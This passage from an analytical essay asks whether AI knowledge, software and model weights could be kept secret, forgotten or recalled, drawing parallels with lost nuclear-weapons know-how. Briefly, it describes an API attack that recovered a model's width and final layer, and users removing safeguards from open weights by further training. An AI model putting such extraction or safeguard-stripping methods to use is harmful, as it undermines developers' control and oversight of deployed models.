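*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, reports that NNSA recognised it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make the material. NNSA planned to build a new plant early, practise in an existing pilot plant, and consider a substitute. The new plant opened about a year late, and NNSA did not use the pilot plant as planned. These problems cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead from September 2007 to September 2008.

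Los Alamos later explained that the process needed an impurity in the original raw material. Modern purification removed it, so the new product came out wrong. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so, as with Damascus steel, fuller records would not necessarily have helped.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, read the audit as showing that bad planning mattered at least as much as lost skills. Bad planning does seem to explain the delay, since better managers would have found the problem sooner, but it does not explain why the problem existed. NNSA did recover the process, and the $69 million was only about 3 per cent of what it spent on refurbishing weapons between 2003 and 2008.

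But NNSA had advantages that a country starting again after complete disarmament would not have. It still had working laboratories, a large budget, thousands of specialists in related fields and old weapons to take apart. When it failed to make a substitute for a different material, used in the B61 bomb, it went back to the original, some of which it could salvage from retired bombs.

### Dismantling the whole system

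MacKenzie and Spinardi did not think that forgetting would be enough to get rid of nuclear weapons. Rebuilding them might be easier than their argument suggested, they wrote, because everyone would know it was possible, related industries would preserve some of the skills, and a government or terrorist group might settle for a crude device. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they added that South Africa's programme had to some extent taken short cuts of this kind. They therefore also wanted plutonium and enriched uranium to be strictly controlled, and governments to see nuclear weapons as not in their interests.

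*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) develops this into a general account. It describes a nuclear weapons complex as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, such as the belief that a great power needs the bomb. Disarmament becomes harder to reverse as more of that system is lost. A state that scrapped its warheads could rearm fairly quickly if it kept the factories, the staff and the belief that it might need the weapons again, but it would have much more to rebuild if it let all of these go. On this view, irreversibility is a matter of degree, and the loss of tacit knowledge is only one contribution to it.

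The historical programmes give a rough idea of how large that contribution might be. A state that returned to the bomb after two generations would have to make its own material and relearn the practical skills, much as France and China did. It would have better computers and a larger literature than they had, but perhaps fewer suppliers and no experienced designers. At a reasonable guess, it would need several years and at least hundreds of skilled people, and probably thousands if it also had to build the nuclear industry. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a thing down without stopping it. They thought such a delay could give inspectors and intelligence agencies time to discover the attempt before it succeeded. The delay's value for disarmament would depend on whether other governments were still watching and were willing to act on what they found.

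## Can the ideas behind frontier AI be kept secret or forgotten?

The main ideas behind frontier AI are in textbooks, as is the basic physics of the atomic bomb. AI companies also have methods they have never published, much as weapons laboratories have classified designs. A third kind of knowledge is simply that something is possible, from which a rival can learn that the work is worth funding but not how to do it. These three kinds of knowledge differ greatly in how easy they are to keep secret.

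### How small the published core is

Much of today's language modelling rests on three published ideas. One is the transformer. Another is the scaling law, which predicts how far a model's loss will fall as the model and its training text grow. OpenAI published an early version in 2020, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, revised it in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how much the model and the text grew, and researchers estimate the other constants from many smaller training runs. DeepMind estimated β at 0.28, so doubling the text shrinks the last term by about 18 per cent. The research group Epoch AI later found that DeepMind's constants fitted DeepMind's own data poorly. But the form of the equation is public, and anyone with some chips can measure the constants again.

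The third idea is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. A model attempts mathematics problems or writes programs, software checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

*microgpt*, a 200-line Python program by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, shows how little code the core needs. It trains a small transformer and then runs it, without any AI software library. The training text is a list of about 32,000 first names. Each letter is a token, and one extra token marks where a name starts and ends, so the model chooses among 27 possibilities at every point. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so random guessing scores −ln(1/27), or about 3.3.

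After each name, the program works backwards through its arithmetic to find how a small change in each of the 4,192 weights would alter the loss. It then nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. After 1,000 names, which takes about a minute on a laptop, the loss is near 2.37. The model is then about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely letters (e^2.37 ≈ 11), and it generates names such as "kamon" and "karai".

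These lines contain the algorithm, and Karpathy calls everything else "just efficiency", but that efficiency is most of the work of building a frontier model. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, *microgpt* takes about 2 × 10⁸ FLOP to train, and the K2 Team's flagship takes roughly 10¹⁶ times as much. Karpathy lists what the program leaves out, including trillions of tokens of filtered text, software that spreads the arithmetic over thousands of chips, and the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Choosing the wrong settings at full scale can also waste millions of dollars.

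A longer program fills some of these gaps. Karpathy's *nanochat* covers every stage from splitting up the text to running a chat website, with scripts for reinforcement learning and scaling-law experiments, in around 8,000 lines (Willison, 2025). The user chooses the number of layers, and the program calculates the model's width, the learning rate and the length of training. Public code therefore now contains some of an engineer's judgement, at least for models that cost less than $1,000 to train. For $72, the program can train a model about as able as GPT-2, which cost OpenAI roughly $43,000 to train in 2019. Karpathy compares talking to it with talking to a kindergartener. The program shows that the public ideas are enough for a working chatbot, but it isn't evidence that they are enough for a frontier model.

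### From open papers to secret methods, and partly back

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of layers, the learning rate and the mixture of training text. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Google published similarly little about how it trained its Gemini models. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

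Chinese developers have published a good deal of what other developers withheld. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI showed that o1's scores rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem, but it did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described how it had trained the model.

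In DeepSeek's method, the model answers the same question several times and software gives each answer a reward r, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, so nobody has to write out a worked solution. With this kind of training alone, an experimental version of R1 went from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent on a difficult American school mathematics competition. DeepSeek also described two approaches that had not worked for it, and knowing about failures can save other groups as much money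 as knowing about a success.

Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether DeepSeek had found the same method or a different one that worked about as well, but the difference hardly matters to a rival.

Other reports have added practical details. Moonshot AI explained in 2025 how a change to its training algorithm prevented sudden jumps in loss during a run of 15.5 trillion tokens. Such jumps later troubled the K2 Team. Raschka's *Implementing LLM Architectures From Scratch* points readers to notes on the design, practice tasks and reward signals of MiMo-V2.6 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

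The published record still has large gaps, such as the training text of DeepSeek's V4 models, and developers seldom publish most of their failed experiments. The most open developers have also tended to be somewhat behind the leaders, so the newest methods may be entirely unpublished. Companies publish because it suits them, and could stop if it no longer did.

### How long a secret method lasts

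The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms in the 1980s and found that rivals usually had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year. They got it from departing staff, suppliers, customers and the products themselves. All of these routes exist in AI, and information passes through some of them unusually easily.

California, where several leading laboratories are based, does not enforce most agreements that would stop an engineer from joining a competitor. In 2021 some of the people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Leaks can spread ideas even faster. Four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a detailed account of its design, describing it as a mixture of experts, though OpenAI did not confirm the account.

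A product can also reveal part of its design. A language model turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary, so the scores follow a pattern, and someone who collects enough of them can work out the list's length, called the model's width. In 2024 a team led by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini used this method to measure the width of several OpenAI models through the company's ordinary paid service. The team also recovered the whole final layer of two small models for under $20. This information is modest, and providers responded by making the attack harder.

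American trade-secret law gives companies limited protection, because it punishes theft but allows rivals to discover the same thing independently or work it out from a product. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Such a conviction may deter other engineers, but it can't remove the knowledge from people who have already read the files.

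Cryptography, the science of codes, has a longer record, because governments and companies eventually admit what they knew. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised essentially the method now called RSA. GCHQ did not acknowledge this until 1997, but it had sole knowledge of the method for only four years, because three researchers at MIT found it independently in 1977. IBM kept its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers, to itself for longer. It knew the technique by 1974 and kept quiet at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes. Academics published the technique around 1990.

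For a restraint on AI, the length of the monopoly matters most, because a method is no longer scarce once a second group has it. In these cases the monopoly lasted from a few months to about sixteen years. The list probably makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because it can't include methods that nobody has leaked or rediscovered.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about findings the two companies were keeping secret. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

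Anthropic publishes some of this work. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, described a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that, earlier in the week of the joint statement, the company also announced a theoretical attack on the newest encryption standards, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. Anthropic withheld the findings that could hurt people who had not yet replaced their encryption.

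The methods seem to have stayed secret so far, but the existence of the work was harder to hide. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traced the private discussions between the laboratories and the government back to the summer and reported that the secret had held for months. Anthropic suspended its research on the subject in October and Google in November, both at the NSA's request, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story. By early December, unnamed sources had told reporters about the pauses.

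The authorities then revealed more themselves, with good reason, since people will not hurry to replace weak encryption unless someone warns them. But attackers also learn from a warning that there is a weakness to find. Anthropic and OpenAI added that the weaknesses did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, so attackers can limit their search to older methods.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have kept the idea scarce alone. VandeHei reported that Google had also told the government of unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent. This is good evidence that a second group may already have a secret idea, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not reveal whether they had found the same weaknesses. They also build similar models from a shared literature, so they are more likely to make the same discovery than two groups chosen at random.

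Commentators disagree about how long the secret can last. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research instead. The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that cryptography gets stronger when people test it, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* that governments can in practice restrict much of this work, but he expected the pause to gain only a few months to a year or two. As general-purpose models improve, finding the same weaknesses gets easier for everyone, including anyone who steals or downloads a good enough model.

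Mowshowitz's position is more convincing than Soghoian's, because even a temporary monopoly can be useful. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027. If everyone else did the same, the secret would lose most of its value to an attacker. A lasting restraint on AI has no such end date, so a delay of a year or two would help it much less.

### Secrecy by law

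Rules the NSA is considering would make this secrecy more formal. Geo News reported that people in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and that the NSA might see any important finding first. One source said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work.

American nuclear law already allows something similar. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call this information "born secret". In principle, a person who has never worked for the government or seen a classified document can break the law by publishing their own idea.

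The main test came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an explanation of the hydrogen bomb that the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article, but six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court decided whether the law was constitutional.

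American scientists found the central idea of the hydrogen bomb in 1951. Born-secret law helped keep it out of print for nearly three decades, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb based on it in 1955, and Britain, China and France had done the same by 1968. The law has been more effective at protecting engineering details, since full designs of modern warheads are still not public. The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium also helped, because without these materials Morland's readers could do little with what they learned.

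Legal secrecy has worked worst for ideas that anyone with a computer can use. In 1978 the NSA had a secrecy order placed on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but the government withdrew the order within months after protests. The controls on encryption programs in the 1990s also failed. A new way of training frontier models is more like the hydrogen bomb because few groups can afford to use it at full scale, but those are the groups it would be most important to restrain.

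### What could still be withheld or forgotten

It is too late to withhold the foundational ideas that have been published, and trying to take them back looks hopeless. *microgpt* would fit on a few sheets of paper, and someone who understood it well could rewrite it from memory. People are also unlikely to forget the ideas, even if they stop using them. Vitruvius's recipe for concrete survived centuries of disuse, and far more people have copies of the main AI papers than ever had copies of his book.

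Unpublished laboratory methods are easier to withhold. A company can keep one secret for months, and perhaps for years if no other group is close to finding it. DeepSeek caught up with o1 in four months, but it did so during a race, with a large budget and constant experiments. If restraint meant that hardly anyone ran large experiments, rediscovery would presumably take longer. Still, several decades is plenty of time for even a slow rediscovery. Once a method has leaked, it is no easier to take back than a published one.

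Secret methods are also the AI ideas most likely to be forgotten. If a laboratory closed and its staff scattered, its unpublished methods could disappear, as the method for making Fogbank nearly did. A later group would have to start from the published methods, but those were enough for DeepSeek and the K2 Team to get close to the frontier.

People all over the world have watched machines write working programs and hold conversations, so nobody can now keep secret that this is possible. Even someone who had never heard of the transformer would know that such a machine can be built. A company can conceal an ability it has not yet shown to outsiders, but it cannot sell that ability without revealing that it exists.

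## Could open-source machine learning software disappear?

Training a frontier model takes far more software than the 200 lines of *microgpt*. Much of it is open source, meaning that its licence lets anyone read, change and share the code its programmers wrote. So many people have copies that a complete loss is very unlikely. But a copy can stop running, because nearly every program depends on others that keep changing.

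### What a training run needs

Engineers usually write a model using a framework, a library that supplies the common building blocks. The most popular is PyTorch, which began at Meta. To multiply two large tables of numbers, PyTorch calls a numerical library that has a fast routine for the make of chip in use. A compiler translates such routines into the chip's own instructions. A driver, the program an operating system uses to control a device, then sends those instructions to the chip. In a large run, other software divides the work among thousands of chips and combines their results.

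| Job | Common examples | Is the source open? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, Google's JAX | Yes |
| Dividing a run among chips | Nvidia's Megatron-LM, Microsoft's DeepSpeed | Yes |
| Passing results between chips | Nvidia's NCCL | Yes |
| Fast arithmetic | Nvidia's cuBLAS and cuDNN | Mostly not |
| Compilers | Triton, LLVM | Yes |
| Final translation for Nvidia chips | Nvidia's ptxas | No |
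| Driver | Nvidia's driver for Linux | Partly |
| Operating system | Linux | Yes |

Nvidia gives away most of the closed parts as binaries, which are files of machine instructions without the source code. The usual PyTorch download for Linux includes several of them, so a huge number of machines already have them. They are as easy to copy as open code, but outsiders can't easily repair them or adapt them to a different chip. Open substitutes replace only part of this software. Triton, for example, lets programmers write their own fast routines, but on Nvidia chips it still needs ptxas for the last step of compiling them. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, publishes the source of most of the equivalent software for its own chips.

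Nvidia's closed software gives it some control over the use of its chips, mainly future ones. The company could refuse to supply a driver for a new chip, which would be of little use without one. Taking back a driver that customers have already installed would be much harder.

### How copies accumulate

Programmers keep their code in a repository, a folder with a record of every change, and nearly all of them manage it with a program called Git. Copying, or "cloning", a repository with Git normally copies its whole history as well as the latest version. An engineer who cloned PyTorch last year to fix a bug therefore has every earlier version of its source code on a laptop.

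Git also lets people trust a copy from a stranger. It labels each version with a hash, a short code calculated from that version's contents and the previous version's hash. If someone alters one letter in an old file, the hashes of that version and every later one change. Anyone who knows the correct hash of the latest version can therefore check the whole history.

Most users install finished packages from an index, such as the Python Package Index, and never clone the source code. Universities and companies run mirrors, which are live copies of these indexes, to make downloads faster. Many firms also keep internal copies of the packages they use so that their products don't break when an outside server fails.

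In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu withdrew his packages from npm, the main index of JavaScript packages. One of them, left-pad, was 11 lines long and added spaces to the start of a piece of text. Many other projects depended on it, often indirectly, and they failed to build once it was gone. npm restored the package within hours. The episode showed that a missing file can stop other software from working even when copies exist and programmers know how to rewrite it.

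### Archives in France and the Arctic

The largest collection of source code is Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that the French computing institute Inria started with UNESCO's support. Software Heritage (2026) reported that it held 28 billion distinct source files in March. A couple of months earlier, it had counted 27 billion from 421 million projects. Zacchiroli (2026), in *Software Heritage*, gave the compressed size as about two petabytes, which would fit on a hundred 20-terabyte hard drives. A government, a large company or a rich hobbyist could afford a full copy.

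The Software Heritage archive already has a mirror running in Greece. In early 2026, a German university was finishing another, and the archive had announced one in Spain. According to Software Heritage's *Roberto Di Cosmo on software sovereignty* (2026), the archive's director encourages the mirrors to use different storage technologies, so that one fault or attack is less likely to destroy them all. Like Git, the archive identifies every file by a hash, which lets the mirrors check one another's contents.

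Software Heritage collects only source code that is already public, so it does not preserve the private training code of AI companies or the closed parts of Nvidia's software. It is also a public institution with a known address, so a court or government could order it to remove code. Enforcing such an order against the holders of thousands of private clones would be harder.

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts most open-source projects, has made an archive that it hopes will last 1,000 years. On 2 February 2020 it took a snapshot of its active public repositories, and its partner Piql wrote the 21 terabytes of data to 186 reels of photographic film. GitHub reported that the reels reached a disused coal mine on Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago, in July 2020. They are stored 250 metres down in permafrost.

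The vault's cutoff date excludes most of the software behind today's language models. PyTorch was already popular, so the vault should contain an early version. But Microsoft released DeepSpeed later that month, and FlashAttention, which computes a central part of the transformer much faster, appeared in 2022. Someone who had only the vault could probably train a model like GPT-2, but would have to write a lot of new software to train a much larger one efficiently.

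According to GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*, the snapshot also leaves out each repository's history, keeping only the latest version of its main branch. It omits binaries larger than 100 kilobytes, except from repositories that at least 250 users had starred (bookmarked). This rule excludes many compiled programs and would exclude most weights, which have their own archives. The film preserves text that people can read and edit, but they would still need a compiler and a computer to run the code.

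GitHub anticipated that problem and later added a "Tech Tree", a set of mostly human-readable works on how people make and use computers, along with the full text of Wikipedia in five languages. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* describes the film as less of a concern than whether anyone in the distant future "will know or care enough" to use it. That concern fits the older cases of lost know-how, in which people often forgot that a craft had existed. But for a restraint lasting decades, the vault adds little to the copies on ordinary drives.

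### What if GitHub closed?

The working copies of open-source projects are much more concentrated than the archives. Roberto Di Cosmo, the director of Software Heritage, estimates that about three-quarters of the world's public software is on GitHub. Many people "fork" a project there, which gives them a personal copy to change, but the fork sits on GitHub's servers along with the original and could be lost with it.

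Sites that host code sometimes close. Zacchiroli mentions Gitorious and Google Code, which once hosted many projects. Governments can also restrict a host that is still open. In 2019 GitHub limited the accounts of developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions, though it kept public repositories available to them.

If GitHub disappeared, most of the code would survive on people's own machines and in the archives. The discussions about bugs, the automatic tests, and the arrangements for deciding who may change a project would be harder to replace, because Git does not copy them with the code. Old bug discussions often explain why a strange-looking line is there, so losing them would make the software harder to maintain. The Internet Archive, an American digital library, set out in 2020 to preserve some of this material.

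China has prepared for a break with American code hosts. Tsinghua University in Beijing runs a public mirror of the Python Package Index, and Alibaba and other companies run their own. In 2020 the Chinese government chose Gitee, a domestic code host, to develop an independent alternative to GitHub. These services exist mostly for speed and convenience, but if the United States ordered PyTorch deleted, they would still hold complete copies under another government's control. A mirror that updates automatically may also copy deletions, so its operators would have to stop the updates in time or keep older versions.

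### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI assistant for programmers. The leak is a useful test of whether published code can be recalled, because Anthropic wanted the code back, had lawyers, and acted within a day or so.

Claude Code is a client program that runs on the user's computer, sends requests to a model over the internet, and carries out the model's instructions, such as editing a file. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported that the leak exposed this software, known as a harness, but no model weights. The harness is still valuable because the assistant's performance depends partly on it.

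A routine update mistakenly included a debugging file of about 60 megabytes. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, the file pointed to a complete copy of the source code on Anthropic's own cloud storage. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* put the total at roughly 512,000 lines. A security researcher noticed the file, and copies of the code spread across GitHub within hours.

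Anthropic responded with a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that lets copyright owners ask a website to remove infringing material. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) had promised not to disable forks automatically unless a notice explicitly covered them. Anthropic's notice did cover them, alleging that most of the forks infringed as much as the original copy. Because of that allegation, and because the network contained more than 100 repositories, GitHub disabled the whole network, which PiunikaWeb (2026) reported was over 8,100 repositories. GitHub (2025) had applied the same rule to an earlier Anthropic notice and disabled 438 repositories.

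Anthropic's takedown request covered too many repositories. Some of the developers had only forked a public repository that Anthropic itself had put on GitHub, and their copies contained nothing from the leak. Within hours Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the rest (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*). Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said the company had not meant to include the legitimate forks. A single notice often affects many repositories. Jenkins reports 2,661 notices and 47,288 affected repositories for 2025, or about 18 per notice.

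Meanwhile, a Korean developer called Sigrid Jin rewrote the core of the program in another language, Python, in one night with the help of OpenAI's coding assistant Codex. The project's description, *claw-code*, calls the result a "clean-room" rewrite that copies none of Anthropic's source. In a traditional clean room, the people who write the new program have never seen the old one, but this rewrite began with a reading of the original's structure. Jenkins doubts that it counts as an independent work, but no court has decided. The rewrite was still on GitHub a month later, and somebody had also put a copy on GitLink, a Chinese code host.

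The first version of the rewrite was a basic foundation, according to its description, and a night's work could not have reproduced many of the features in the original half a million lines of code. But a competitor could learn from it the main points of how Anthropic manages a long programming task, without using any leaked files.

heise online's *Claude Code Leak* concluded that companies can probably no longer protect software just by keeping its source secret. That goes too far. Secrecy protects code well enough while nobody leaks it, and Anthropic did not lose the code with which it trains its models. The better lesson is about what happens afterwards. The takedown made the leaked files harder to find on the most popular site, and so it may have reduced casual copying. It could not reach the files that people had already downloaded, and AI made it cheap to express the same design in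 new code that the notice did not cover.

A government trying to recall training software would have stronger tools than Anthropic had, such as searches and prison sentences, but its job would be harder. Anthropic was trying to remove copies that were a few hours or days old, while people in many countries have been legally downloading PyTorch for about a decade.

### Does old code still run?

A file of source code stays exactly the same as long as someone copies it to a new drive now and then, but the software around it changes.

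Suppose a researcher wrote a training program in 2019 and noted only that it needs PyTorch, without giving a version. Somebody who installs the program today gets the latest PyTorch, in which some functions may have new names or behave differently. The 2019 version may not work with the current version of Python. An older Python may need an older operating system, which may have no driver for the chips in a new server. Programmers call this dependency decay, or less formally "bit rot".

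The risk grows quickly with the number of dependencies. If a program needs 50 packages and each has a 99 per cent chance of still working, the chance that all of them work is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

This assumes the packages fail independently, which real packages often do not, but it shows why a program can stop working even if each of its parts is quite reliable. It also explains the appeal of a program like *microgpt*, which needs only Python.

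Jupyter notebooks are documents that combine code with its results, and scientists often publish them with papers. For *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2024), Sheeba Samuel and Daniel Mietchen tried to rerun 15,817 notebooks that listed the packages they needed. They could install all of those packages for 10,388 notebooks. Only 1,203, fewer than 8 per cent of the 15,817, then ran without an error, and 879 of those gave the same results as before.

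That figure overstates how much code people would lose. The testing was automated, and nobody fixed even simple faults. Some notebooks failed because a data file was missing, and others had perhaps never worked on any machine except their author's. In a 2022 study of more than 9,000 research programs written in R, Ana Trisovic and her colleagues found that 74 per cent failed at first, but only 56 per cent failed after an automatic clean-up of common mistakes. A skilled person with a few hours for each program would presumably rescue many more. Major AI frameworks are also in much better condition than the average scientist's notebook, because thousands of people use them every day and report what breaks.

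Engineers can slow the decay by recording the exact version of every package, or by storing a program together with its packages in a single file called a container. A container from 2020 will often run unchanged today. But it normally leaves out the core of the operating system and part of the driver, and it needs a chip that can run its instructions. If that chip is unavailable, ordinary programs can run on an emulator, which is software that imitates an old computer on a new one, but an emulated AI chip would be far too slow for training a large model.

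Chip makers also drop support for their older products. CUDA 13, the 2025 version of Nvidia's programming tools, no longer compiles programs for the V100, the chip on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. Owners of V100s can still use version 12, so this is closer to obsolescence than to decay. If restraint froze the whole system, with the same chips, drivers and programs, the old software would keep working for as long as the chips did. Decay would become a problem when people had to replace broken machines with different ones.

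Code can survive for decades if somebody pays for its upkeep. Banks and governments still depend on programs in COBOL, a language from 1959, partly because IBM has kept its newer mainframes able to run older code. People who understand these programs are harder to find. When unemployment claims soared in New Jersey in April 2020, the governor publicly appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, because the state was short of people who could change its decades-old programs quickly.

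### AI agents as maintainers

AI can now do much of this maintenance. Bun, for example, is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code itself depends on it. In 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude models to move its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many memory-handling errors. The work took 11 days, and *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that a small team would have needed a year.

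Sumner, who works for Anthropic, first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers into a guide. He tried the translation method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked in parallel, at a peak rate of about 1,300 lines a minute. At least two more copies checked each change, with instructions to assume it was wrong.

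A reviewing copy of Claude found a mistake that the compiler had accepted but that could have crashed the program. The new code passed memory to another library, which would release it later, but also released the same memory immediately. Claude identified the mistake from its knowledge of how the other library worked.

None of the translated code worked at first. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors. After that, the agents worked until Bun passed its existing tests, which contain about a million checks. According to Willison (2026), the work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Willison also noted that Claude Code had used the new version since 17 June and that hardly anybody had noticed.

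Sumner had advantages that someone reviving an archived program might lack. He had a working original to compare with and knew what it was supposed to do. Bun's tests were written in a different language from Bun itself, so he could run the same tests on the old and new versions. An abandoned research program may have no tests.

Training software is also harder to test than most software. A test can check a multiplication in seconds, but a slight error in how thousands of chips combine their results may show up only after several weeks, as a model that learns a little worse. The agents would have even less information about Nvidia's closed software, because they would have to work out its behaviour from machine instructions. They could still port PyTorch to a new chip if its maker supplied good documentation, and this would probably be cheap compared with a large training run.

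These agents are advanced AI, so a restraint might limit them too. If it stopped only the training of new models, existing models could keep maintaining old software for as long as people had chips to run them. If it also took away the agents, human programmers would have to do the work. Sumner estimates that a small team could port half a million lines in about a year. A government or company that wanted to keep its training software working for decades could afford that, provided it could still find programmers who understood the code.

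## Can model weights be contained or deleted?

Weights are easier to preserve than training software because they never need an update. Anyone with the weights, a short program that describes the model's design, and enough chips can run the model without its developer's permission. Containing a model therefore mostly means preventing the first leak.

### What a copy costs

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A good office internet line carries a billion bits per second, so sending the model takes

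8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds

or a little over two hours. Developers can often store each weight in half a byte with only a small loss of quality, which halves the time.

Training a frontier model costs far more than copying it. Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the training would have taken about 46 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $92 million, excluding research and failed experiments. A drive that can hold a trillion-weight model costs perhaps $100, so the first copy of a frontier model costs roughly a million times as much as the second.

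### What is already public

Most developers who publish weights put them on the website of Hugging Face, an American company. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models there in 2025. The 200 most popular accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads, while about half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads. If its owner deleted the page, an obscure model could easily disappear, but a popular one would survive because so many copies exist elsewhere.

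The largest models may be widely held even though few people can run them. Among the most popular models, those with 1 to 9 billion weights typically got only about four times as many downloads as those with more than 100 billion. Download counts are a rough guide to the number of copies, because automated systems fetch the same small files repeatedly.

Several models published in 2026 have more than a trillion weights, including Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion). Moonshot's Kimi website describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the same model after much more reinforcement learning, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November that the files were on Hugging Face. Amazon released Ergo, which has about 1.1 trillion weights, on 1 December. The investor Tunguz also listed Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion weights and was previewed in July, and Inkling, a model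 from the American start-up Thinking Machines with 975 billion.

### How far open models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, most recently measured the gap between open and closed models on 3 December. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by this measure. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

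Other measurements give somewhat longer lags:

- Epoch AI found an average of four months on its own index for the first part of 2026.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, judging by how long a task a model can finish.
- For hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported six to seven months in October.
- The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

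*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private tests probably measure real ability better. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The true lag behind the best model in existence is therefore probably longer than three months, though a lag of many years seems implausible.

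These lags apply when everyone keeps training. Open developers would presumably catch up if only the closed laboratories stopped. If everyone stopped, the gap would stay the same, and the public would keep models that had been at or near the frontier less than a year earlier.

### Why nobody can recall a release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a customer, fix a safeguard or switch the model off. AISI notes that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses all of these options. The model runs on machines the developer can't see, and users can remove its safeguards with a little more training. Such changes also make copies harder to find. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models built from Alibaba's Qwen family, and each changed file has a different hash from the original, so a search for exact duplicates would miss it.

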